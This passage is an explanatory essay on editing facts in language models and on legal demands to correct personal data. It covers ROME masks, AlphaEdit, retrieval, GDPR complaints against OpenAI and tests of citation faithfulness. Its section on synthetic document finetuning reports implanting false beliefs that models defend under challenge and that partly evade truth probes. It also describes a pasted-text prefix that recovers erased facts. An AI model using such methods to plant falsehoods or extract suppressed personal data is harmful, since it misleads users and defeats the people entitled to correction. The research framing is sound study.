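### One mask for thousands of edits

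ROME can replace a fact by changing a single layer, which is surprising if models can reach that fact by several routes. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, propose that the edit overrides the old fact without removing it from the network. They tested this by trying to recover old facts with a mask.

A mask is a grid of ones and zeros, with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. A one keeps the edited weight and a zero removes it. In the earlier two-number example, ROME edited the identity matrix to [[0.64, −0.48], [0.12, 1.16]], which changed the output for k = (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). A mask that removes the weights −0.48 and 0.12 gives an output of about (0.38, 0.93), which is closer to the old output than to the new one.

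Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained one mask to reverse all of them by minimising

loss = βD + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log(P(old) / P(new))).

D measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from those of the unedited model, and β is a fixed coefficient. The second term penalises the mask if s, the share of weights it removes, exceeds 10 percent. The last term reaches zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

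If each edit depended on different weights, a mask trained on some edits would fail on others. Holmov and colleagues therefore tested their mask on 1,700 edits not used to train it. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers and tested it on 1,000 different edits. The table gives the results for unseen edits as percentages.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer more probable than new | Same top answer as before editing |
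|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without a mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases. The ROME mask also reversed edits for ten kinds of relation absent from its training, in 77 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59 percent for LLaMA. Its training didn't include these old answers, so the mask can't have supplied them.

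Only 18 percent of the weights the mask removed were ones that ROME had changed a lot, so the mask did not simply undo the largest changes. A simpler method, which removed the most heavily changed weights first, had to remove about 30 percent of the layer to reverse 90 percent of the edits.

Holmov and colleagues next examined what the mask prevented. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the new answer about 35 times as hard as it had pushed the original answer before the edit. Attention blocks in later layers then amplified this signal, while the later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. With the mask in place, the amplification by attention blocks largely disappeared. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it.

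In a last test, they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. Most of ROME's success evidently depends on the weights that the mask removes. But they go too far in calling the shared mechanism necessary for editing, because more than a third of the edits still succeeded.

### What a recovered fact proves

When the old answer returns, the edit can't have destroyed it, but this doesn't show where the model had stored it. ROME adds a correction to a weight matrix, so the original weights remain part of the sum. Even if the edited layer held the only copy of Jane Doe's old date, a mask that weakened the correction could bring the date back. The mask results are therefore evidence against overwriting, but they don't show whether the fact was stored in one location, in several copies or in shared parts.

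Causal tracing may also describe recall correctly. Hase and colleagues don't reject it. They argue that it shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, which is a different question from editing. Tracing did, for example, point to the token at which ROME works best.

Holmov and colleagues tested two editing methods on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so other methods or larger models might behave differently. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this limitation in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* by rerunning the mask test with five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In 62 to 83 percent of cases, the masked model's top answer again matched the unedited model's.

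Their own method recovers facts without changing the weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edits and put it in front of questions about 1,000 other edited facts. It restored the original top answer in 80 percent of cases on average, and a prefix made of ordinary text did so in 49 percent. Finding that text requires access to the weights, but anyone could then paste it into a chat window.

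In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix changed the keys that reach the edited layers and reduced the edit's contribution by 64 to 87 percent. This can't fully explain why some facts came back, because the contribution fell by a similar amount for facts that didn't. The prefix also raised the accuracy of unedited models from 35.8 to 55.1 percent on average, so some of its success may come from generally better recall. Baser and colleagues accept that a recovered answer doesn't prove the old knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

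These tests still don't include the largest commercial models. Holmov and colleagues also didn't test methods such as MEND, because these methods require training a second network, which takes too much compute.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The existing tests mostly use facts from ordinary training text, where nobody can say how often a fact appeared or which other statements gave it away. A decisive experiment would use invented people with random birthdays. Researchers would train one model on all of them and a control model on the same text without Jane Doe's birthday. A guess would be right only about once in 365 attempts, so even a modest rate of recovery would be informative. The test would have five steps:

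1. Trace Jane Doe's date and select the weights to which the trace points.
2. Change only those weights until the date is no more probable than in the control model. In fresh copies, do the same with random sets of weights of equal size.
3. Ask for the date in open questions, multiple-choice questions and forms, with and without written reasoning.
4. Try to recover the date with masks and prefixes trained only on other people. Use them on the control model as well.
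5. Measure the changes in everyone else's dates, especially those of people whose activations resemble Jane's.

Researchers would repeat this for several hundred people, since facts differ. The competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | Where removal works | Whether the date comes back | Other people's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | Only in the traced weights | No | Unchanged |
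| Several copies | Only in all the copies together | Yes, if any copy remains | Unchanged |
| Shared parts | In many different sets of weights | Less often as more of the shared parts change | Change, most of all for similar people |

A mixture is also possible. The network might have a single access unit for Jane that leads to shared parts. Suppressing that unit would hide all her facts at once, and a prefix might reveal them again.

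A small version of the test is feasible now. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) reports tests of the editors ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on a purpose-built 12-layer model, including how many of other people's facts changed. Each editor caused 50 to 63 percent less forgetting in one of the two set-ups than in the other, so whether a fact has a location may depend on how the model learned it. To find out how a commercial assistant stores a birthday, its developer would have to add invented people to the training text and run the test on that model.

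## Whether a corrected fact stays corrected

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations* (2024) identified the complainant as Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who confirmed it. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't. It could filter prompts that contained his name, but that would have blocked everything else about him. OpenAI also didn't tell him what data it held on him or where the data came from.

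The complaint is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 15 lets people find out what data a company holds about them and where the data came from, and Article 16 lets them make the company correct mistakes. These rules cover most of what an inspector needs, but they don't provide proof that an answer depended on a particular item.

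Under the 1995 law that the GDPR replaced, people could demand correction, erasure or blocking "as appropriate". SCL's *GDPR*, a legal comment, points out that the right to correction in Article 16 has no such qualification. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a filter is enough.

noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes a second complaint, this one in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crime was invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct. OpenAI later had ChatGPT search the web when users ask who someone is, and the story stopped appearing. noyb objects that the false information may still be in the model, and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further.

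Both cases were still open in autumn 2026. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that the case wasn't Austria's alone. By January 2025 the case was with a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its main European office in Ireland. The Norwegian case went to the same regulator. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the organisation's cases, shows the first complaint as pending two years and five months after filing, and the second after one year and eight months.

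The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has sections on transparency, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on accuracy. The scope of the law is also unsettled. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen say that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. An invented date of birth looks factual, so it would probably count as personal data.

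### Four measures of a correction

If a regulator ordered a developer to correct Jane Doe's date, both would need a way to tell whether it had worked. Researchers use four measures, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as shares of test questions. The table applies them to an edit that changes the date from 3 May 1980 to 5 March 1980.

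| Measure | Example question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edited question gets the new answer | When was Jane Doe born? | 5 March 1980 |
| Generalization: reworded questions get it too | What is Jane Doe's birthday? | 5 March 1980 |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay the same | When was Ben born? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability: the model uses the new fact in questions that follow from it | What is Jane Doe's star sign? | Pisces |

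The tests of ROME already included something like the first three: the edited statement, its rephrasings and its neighbours. They left out portability, as many studies of editing still do.

### What follows from a birthday

Researchers call the consequences of a changed fact ripple effects. Suppose that a user asks how old the winner of the 2015 Hill Medal was at the award ceremony. The model needs three facts and a calculation:

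1. Jane Doe won the medal in 2015.
2. She was born on 5 March 1980.
3. The ceremony took place on 10 April 2015.
4. She was therefore 35.

With the old date, the answer is 34. This is a multi-hop question, meaning the model must combine several facts to answer it. The developer has edited only the second fact, and the question contains neither Jane Doe's name nor the words "date of birth".

After the correction, the model should also give Jane Doe as an answer when someone asks who was born on 5 March 1980. If she has a twin brother, his birth date should change too. A tester who didn't know they were twins might ask for his birth date as an unrelated question and count the correct new date as damage, so locality and portability both depend on what the tester considers related.

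ROME's design may explain why multi-hop questions are hard. The edit takes effect when the vector for "Jane Doe" passes through one middle layer. In the medal question, the model must identify the winner before it can use the new date, and it may not do so until after that layer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) likewise describes edits that change the stored fact but leave the model's reasoning pathways unchanged. Its method, MCircKE, traces those pathways and restricts the weight changes to them.

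In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out a more general problem: an edit specifies the answer to one prompt, and many different models would give that answer. One might give Jane's birthday as 5 March but her star sign as still Taurus, while another gets every consequence of the new date right. The training signal for the edit is the same for both, so which one results depends on other things, such as the choice of layer or the size of the training steps.

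### How a small edit could do wide damage

Ren and colleagues have a theory of why editing one fact can disturb unrelated answers. They collect the vectors that a layer produces for n inputs and work out the directions in which these vectors vary, from the strongest to the weakest. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the signal in that direction is σ/√n. If an edit shifts the layer's output by c in that direction, the relative change is

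R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n |c| / σ.

The same shift therefore disturbs the signal more in a direction where it is usually weak. If the typical signal is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an edit that shifts the output by 0.1 in both changes the first signal by 1 percent and the second by ten times its usual size. Real differences are much larger. In layer 10 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest signal was about 40 million times the size of the weakest.

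Shifts can add up over many edits. In the worst case, 1,000 edits each shift the weak signal by 0.1 with the same sign, for a total of 100, or 10,000 times its usual size. If the signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about 3, which is still 300 times the usual size. These sums are only a rough guide, because Ren and colleagues also found that the weak directions change during a long series of edits.

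A large R may not harm the model's answers, because later layers may make little use of a weak direction. Ren and colleagues therefore compared R with test scores as the number of edits grew. For ROME, a larger R went with lower scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Even the ROME result is weak evidence that distortion causes errors, since both would increase with the number of edits if something else were causing the errors. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right.

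### What survived a long series of edits

The experiments by Ren and colleagues do not depend on whether the theory is correct. They edited facts from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions, into several models. Each edited model answered in its own words, and a second model judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

Many earlier tests used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the beginning of the right answer and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. This can make an edit look better than it is. For example, an edit might be meant to change Jane's date from 3 May 1980 to 5 March 1980, but leave the model with the old date. If the tester supplies "5 March", the model will probably continue with "1980", which is correct for both dates, and get credit for it even though it would have given the old date without help.

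Ren and colleagues edited the full ZsRE set into Llama 3.1 8B, one fact after another. After all the edits, AlphaEdit scored 69.5 percent on reliability, which measures whether the model can state the new facts, but 8.6 percent on portability, which measures whether it can answer questions that follow from them. It scored 55.5 percent on generalization and 8.4 percent on locality. Most other weight editors, including ROME and MEND, scored near zero on all four measures.

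SCR, a simple retrieval method, beat them all. It keeps the new facts as text outside the model and copies the relevant ones into the context window. GRACE also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it stores corrections as internal vectors instead of text. Ren and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives some of the results in percent.

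| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| ROME, edits in sequence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, edits in sequence | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE, edits in sequence | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR, edits in sequence | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

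GRACE hardly ever recognised a reworded question. With SCR, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the follow-up questions that measure portability, even though the new fact was in its prompt. Some of those questions require other facts that the model may not know, so the editing method isn't always the cause of a low portability score. But AlphaEdit raised portability only about 3 points above the unedited model's score, while SCR raised it 41.

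Weight edits also damaged other abilities. In tests of mathematical reasoning, ROME lowered this model's average accuracy by 2.7 points after 10 edits and eliminated nearly all of it after 100. MEND reduced accuracy to zero after 10 edits. AlphaEdit barely changed it after 100, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that weight editing consistently harms core abilities.

AlphaEdit did much worse when Ren and colleagues tested it on events instead of single facts. An event involves several people or things and several attributes at once. Jane Doe's move to a new employer, for example, would change her job title, her city and two lists of staff. SCR had the best results in nearly all of these tests.

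Weight editing does have an advantage in answering speed. An edited model answers as fast as before, whereas SCR has to search its store and process a longer prompt for every question. But SCR makes corrections faster. Editing was fastest for methods that store text, slower for those that store vectors, and slowest for those that change weights. No method was fast at both editing and answering.

### A locality score that starts at 15.5

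One number in the table can't be what its name suggests. Locality is supposed to be the share of unrelated questions that get the same answer before and after the edit:

locality = questions with the same answer as before / all unrelated questions.

An unedited model's answers haven't changed, so it should score 100 percent, but it scored 15.5 percent. The most likely explanation is that the judge compared its answers with the correct ones from the data set, and the model got only 15.5 percent right.

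If so, a method that changes nothing would score 15.5, which is exactly what GRACE and SCR score. AlphaEdit's score of 8.0 would then mean that the share of correct answers fell by about half, which is serious damage but far less than a locality of 8 percent suggests. By this measure, a single ROME edit, which scored 3.0, did more harm than the whole series of AlphaEdit edits.

Such a score also misses changes in answers that were already wrong. If an edit to Jane Doe's date replaced one false birthday for Ben with another, the model's answer about Ben would count as wrong both times. To find out whether an edit changed anything else, an inspector has to save the model's answers beforehand and compare them with its answers afterward. AlphaEdit's 8.4 on Llama 3.1 8B likewise means little without the unedited model's score. Ren and colleagues report that a token-level check supported their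 results on locality.

### Chat models that do use the new fact

In October 2026 Ye and colleagues published results more favorable to classic weight editing. They argue that most multi-hop tests require too much at once. A typical test gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and requires the answer in the next few tokens. Users of a chat assistant instead ask a question and let the assistant work through the steps.

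Ye and colleagues asked edited models multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages, without further instructions, and had another model score each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with the edited fact.

| Model | No edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

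With ROME on Qwen3.5, most replies scored at one extreme or the other, which the average does not show. Full marks went to the 56.7 percent of replies that used the new fact throughout, while the 24.2 percent that did not use it earned none.

Most of the correct replies stated the intermediate fact before the final answer, including 81.3 percent of those from the edited Qwen model. This fits the explanation based on ROME's design. Once the model has written "The winner was Jane Doe", her name is in the context window, so the name's vector now passes through the edited layer. Ye and colleagues also found that models with better general abilities made better use of the edits, so some of the older failures may reflect weak models.

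These results are consistent with the collapse that Ren and colleagues observed. ROME scored 100 percent on the edited statements for two of these three models and 99.2 percent for the third. Such scores would be very unlikely after a long series of edits, so each model probably contained only one edit at a time. The questions also followed relations forwards from the edited fact, while Ren and colleagues' portability tests included reversed relations.

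The edits still affected other facts about the same subject. For example, the model might complete "Jane Doe works for" with the newly inserted date. Ye and colleagues tested the Qwen model for this, again using unfinished sentences. When asked for a different fact about the subject, it rated the inserted answer above the correct one in 67 percent of cases after ROME and 75 percent after MEMIT, compared with 6 percent without an edit.

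Part of this comes from the step size that later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. The search for the vector v that produces the new answer takes such large steps that v ends up far outside the range of vectors the model normally produces. Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's step size from 0.5 to 0.01. On Llama, this change did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, an earlier and more elaborate method for reducing the spillover.

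### Training on thousands of documents

Slocum and colleagues judged corrections by belief depth, which depends on whether the model answers follow-up questions correctly, how it responds to challenges, and its activations. They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning.

In synthetic document finetuning, the developer first writes a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen statement is true, including background and consequences. A language model then plans, writes and revises many documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The developer trains the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction as in its original training. The web pages, and a tag in front of each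 synthetic document, help keep the model from mentioning the new fact in unrelated answers.

The experiment used 24 false statements in four classes of plausibility:

- events after the model's training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
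- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

To make the comparison fair, Slocum and colleagues chose the best of 20 persuasive system prompts for each statement. For AlphaEdit, they broke the long description into single-sentence edits.

Some tests covered consequences several steps removed from the false statement. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F should estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models with a system prompt and models trained on documents both relied on the false statements in such estimates, except for many of the egregious statements. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a statement without making the model's answers consistent.

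The other two methods gave different results when the models were challenged. In one test, the model read that its developers had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false statement over four turns of conversation. Models given the statement only in a system prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly defended it, sometimes citing supporting details from the invented world, though they did so less consistently for the egregious errors. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

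Slocum and colleagues attribute much of this success to the variety of the documents, which helped models apply the fact in other tasks better than paraphrases of the original description did. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' argument, because thousands of documents spell out many of the consequences that a single edit leaves open, and far fewer different models would therefore fit the training text.

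The internal evidence was more mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified the implanted statements as true after both prompting and document training, again except for egregious errors. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false and 20 true statements and training probes specifically to distinguish true from false statements, including the implanted ones. These probes could still pick out most of the false statements, but they failed on all the events after the end of the training text and on three of the five earlier events. A probe that succeeds may be responding to a quirk of the synthetic documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the statement.

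Jane Doe's birthday resembles the earlier events because the new date is plausible and little training text contradicts it, so document training should work well for it. But a developer would have to generate thousands of documents about a private person's birthday to fix one date, and Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted one statement at a time. They tested whether the new statement held up, but did not test whether an attacker could still extract the old one. Every statement in their main experiment was false, so the method makes errors as durable as corrections.

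### Reasoning that returns to the old fact

Many current assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the old fact more chances to reappear. Ren and colleagues saw this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The edited model would produce the right next token, then recall the outdated fact as it reasoned and drop the correction. Sometimes it made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the two. Earlier work suggests that models use different weights when they reason than when they answer directly. This may help explain the problem, since an edit may not affect all of those weights.

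*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that also process images. In one example, a model received a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university together with an edit identifying it as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit looked almost perfect. When the model wrote freely, it identified the Mexican library in its reasoning and rejected the edit. Huang and colleagues therefore count an edit as successful only if the model answers correctly and bases its answer on the new fact in its written reasoning. When image and edit conflicted, one method's score fell by 99 percentage points under this stricter rule.

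Rejecting a false caption is sensible, so these cases are weak evidence of how a model would treat a true correction to a birthday. Huang and colleagues also found a more worrying problem with Vision-R1, a model that has to put its reasoning and its answer between fixed markers. None of its output kept this format after ordinary finetuning or after either of two other methods that train weights for the edit. Placing the new fact in the prompt preserved the format in 85.5 percent of cases. Their own method, CRANE, retrieves corrections from a store and trains the model once to decide when to follow them. It passed the strict test in 96.9 percent of the conflicting cases.

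Putting correct facts into the prompt isn't always enough. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, using 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. A typical question, dated September 2025, asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister will start from the wrong person. Feng and colleagues identified which necessary facts each model lacked, supplied exactly those, and compared its answers with and without them.

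The gains were small, and in some cases the models did worse with the correct facts than without them. They also did worse as the number of new facts in the prompt grew. Some models failed to adopt the facts, while others adopted them but reasoned badly. So if the software retrieves Jane's correct date along with corrections for nine other people, the assistant may still miscalculate her age.

The best evidence that a correction can survive reasoning comes from document training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false statements in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and had it reason for increasing lengths before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In the cake example, the model considered 350°F, noted that this was common advice, and still settled on 450°F. Beyond 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, so the result may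 not hold for newer models that can reason usefully for much longer.

### What a developer could promise Jane Doe

Each method supports a different promise. The table assumes that the developer has tested the correction and that it passed.

| Method | What the developer can promise | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on her name | The assistant won't show the date in replies that the filter catches | The filter hides true information too, and the model keeps the date |
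| Correct date in a prompt or retrieved text | The assistant will usually give the new date when the text reaches it | The old date may return in long reasoning, under challenge or when the search fails |
| One edit with ROME or MEMIT | A direct question will get the new date | Other answers about her may change, and further edits may ruin the model |
| A series of edits with AlphaEdit | Most direct questions will get the new answers | The model will often not use them in related questions |
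| Synthetic document finetuning | The assistant will mostly use the new date in other tasks and defend it | Nobody has shown that the old date is gone |

OpenAI offered Schrems the first of these. Web search, which stopped the false story about Holmen, belongs in the second row. Deleting an entry from an external database lets a developer promise more firmly that the information is gone from the database, but not that it is gone from the model's weights.

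None of the five lets a developer promise that the old date no longer exists in the model. A single mask brought back most of the facts that ROME and MEMIT had replaced, which is direct evidence that those facts were still there. noyb argues that Holmen can't be sure of complete erasure unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Even retraining would not guarantee a correct birthday, because a model that has never seen Jane Doe's date can still make one up, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai.

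For a single birth date, the most defensible course is to keep the correction in readable text outside the model and test the assistant with follow-up questions, such as the person's age and star sign. The text can stay in place when the model is replaced, unlike an edit to the model's weights, but the developer would have to repeat the tests with every new model.

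## Whether the record shows what an answer depended on

Suppose a developer has put Jane Doe's correct date of birth in an external store, and the assistant now answers "5 March 1980" with a link to the entry. Although the entry is true and matches the answer, the model may have learned the same date in training and not used the entry. To find out whether the answer depended on the entry, an inspector has to change the entry and see whether the answer changes.

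### Changing the record and asking again

The test has three steps:

1. Ask for the date many times with the store as it is, and count the answers.
2. Replace the date in the store with one that the assistant would hardly ever give by chance, such as 17 November 1980. Keep the model, the instructions and the question the same.
3. Ask again as many times as before, and count how often the new date comes back.

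The result is a difference between two shares:

effect = P(17 November, entry changed) − P(17 November, entry unchanged).

If the assistant gives 17 November in 45 of 50 runs after the change and in none before it, the effect is 0.9, with a margin of error of less than 0.1. The share before the change is a control, and the inspector should measure it even though it is usually close to zero for an unusual date.

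The table shows the test for a date that is in the store, in the weights, or in both. The new value is 17 November in each case.

| Dates before the test | First answer | What the inspector changes | New answer | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store: 3 May; weights: none | 3 May | Store | 17 November | The answer relied on the store |
| Store: none; weights: 3 May | 3 May | Weights, in a copy of the model | 17 November | The answer relied on the weights, provided that the edit changed nothing else |
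| Store: 5 March; weights: 3 May | 5 March | Store | 17 November | The answer relied on the store |
| Store: 5 March; weights: 3 May | 5 March | Store | 3 May | The answer relied on the store, but the model does not accept every date it finds there |
| Store: 5 March; weights: 3 May | 3 May | Store | 3 May | The answer did not rely on the store |
| Store: 3 May; weights: 3 May | 3 May | Store | 3 May | The weights were enough for this answer; the store may have been enough too |

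The inspector usually doesn't know which date the weights hold. Deleting the entry and asking again can reveal that date, because the assistant then has to answer from its weights, refuse or make something up.

In the last row, the store and the weights matched until the inspector introduced a conflict. A model may copy a date that matches its training and reject one that doesn't, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret without knowing how models handle such conflicts.

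### How models settle conflicts

Early experiments disagreed on whether models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In 2021 Longpre and others swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models kept to their trained answers about 47 percent of the time. In 2024 Xie and others gave models fluent passages written around a false claim, and the models adopted the claim about 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to coherence, since a passage with one swapped name still fits the original name better. An inspector who changes only Jane Doe's birthday on a web page could have the same problem if the page also gives her age. Changing the age too would make the page coherent, but the test would no longer isolate one fact.

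Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, a single sentence supplied a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. In one condition, the model received this sentence together with the question. In another, it first answered from its own knowledge and then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, it was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

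| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, little-known subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

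The instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the wrong answer almost every time. Developers often put such instructions in a system prompt that users can't read, so an inspector needs to test the assistant with the system prompt it has in ordinary use.

An assistant's earlier answers can also affect whether it accepts a wrong one. Once GPT-5.5 had given its own answer in an earlier turn, it adopted the wrong one in 84.0 percent of cases. When the prompt only told it that it had given that answer before, it did so in 98.2 percent. An inspector should therefore start a new conversation for each run. Otherwise the assistant's first answer could make it resist the changed entry, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the date came from the weights.

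These results have limits. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so the sentence often had no correct knowledge to contradict. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of its replies after a first answer, which makes it seem to keep its first answer more often than it did. Some of the false answers were also absurd. Llama rejected one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, so a test date for Jane Doe should be plausible.

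The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers from memory or from the text it is given. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But in one model, Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Additional training after the first stage made one family of models rely more on memory and another less.

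Even irrelevant text can change the outcome. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29 to 93 percent in one older model, Pythia 2.8B. The share fell in several newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context isn't a stable property of a model. A test of Jane Doe's entry therefore applies only to the prompt the inspector used, and a user who asks differently may get a date that doesn't come from the entry. The inspector should also avoid replacing a deleted entry with unrelated text, which could itself change the answer.

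They also found a simpler reason why a model may follow a text. Even without a conflict, the smaller models could not identify who wrote the books in the test, so they had no other name to give in place of the one supplied.

A subject's popularity only roughly predicts whether a model will resist information in its prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were harder to persuade about facts that change or that people dispute, and that this predicted their resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata measured such instability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found that it had no independent effect, though popularity did. That study used mostly stable facts. Jane Doe's birthday is stable and she isn't famous, so a current assistant would probably follow the store if the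 entry reached its prompt and the instructions didn't discourage using it.

### Citations that fit and citations that are faithful

Tests of citation accuracy check only whether the linked page supports the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that the page also helped to produce the statement. A link after a date may therefore not show where the assistant got the date, even if the linked page confirms it.

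Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, turn this assumption into a definition. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document was among those that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then attach a document that mentions Berlin, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If the document only praises the city's night life, the citation is both wrong and unfaithful. If it states that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct but still unfaithful. Readers can't recognise a citation of this second kind, because the answer and the link look the same as they would if the model had used the document.

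Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. The first alters the relevant information in the cited document. The model should then either write something different or reach the same statement in another way, such as from memory. Suppose the inspector changes Jane Doe's birthday on the cited page to 17 November and the assistant still writes 5 March. The original citation may still have been faithful, since the model could have switched to memory because the changed page was surprising. But if the assistant still cites the changed page for 5 March, the new citation is certainly wrong.

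The other test is to add irrelevant text, which shouldn't change which document the model cites. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite sources in its answers. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation and appended them to other documents. When an answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was a random document, 57 percent if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

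Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in its prompt.

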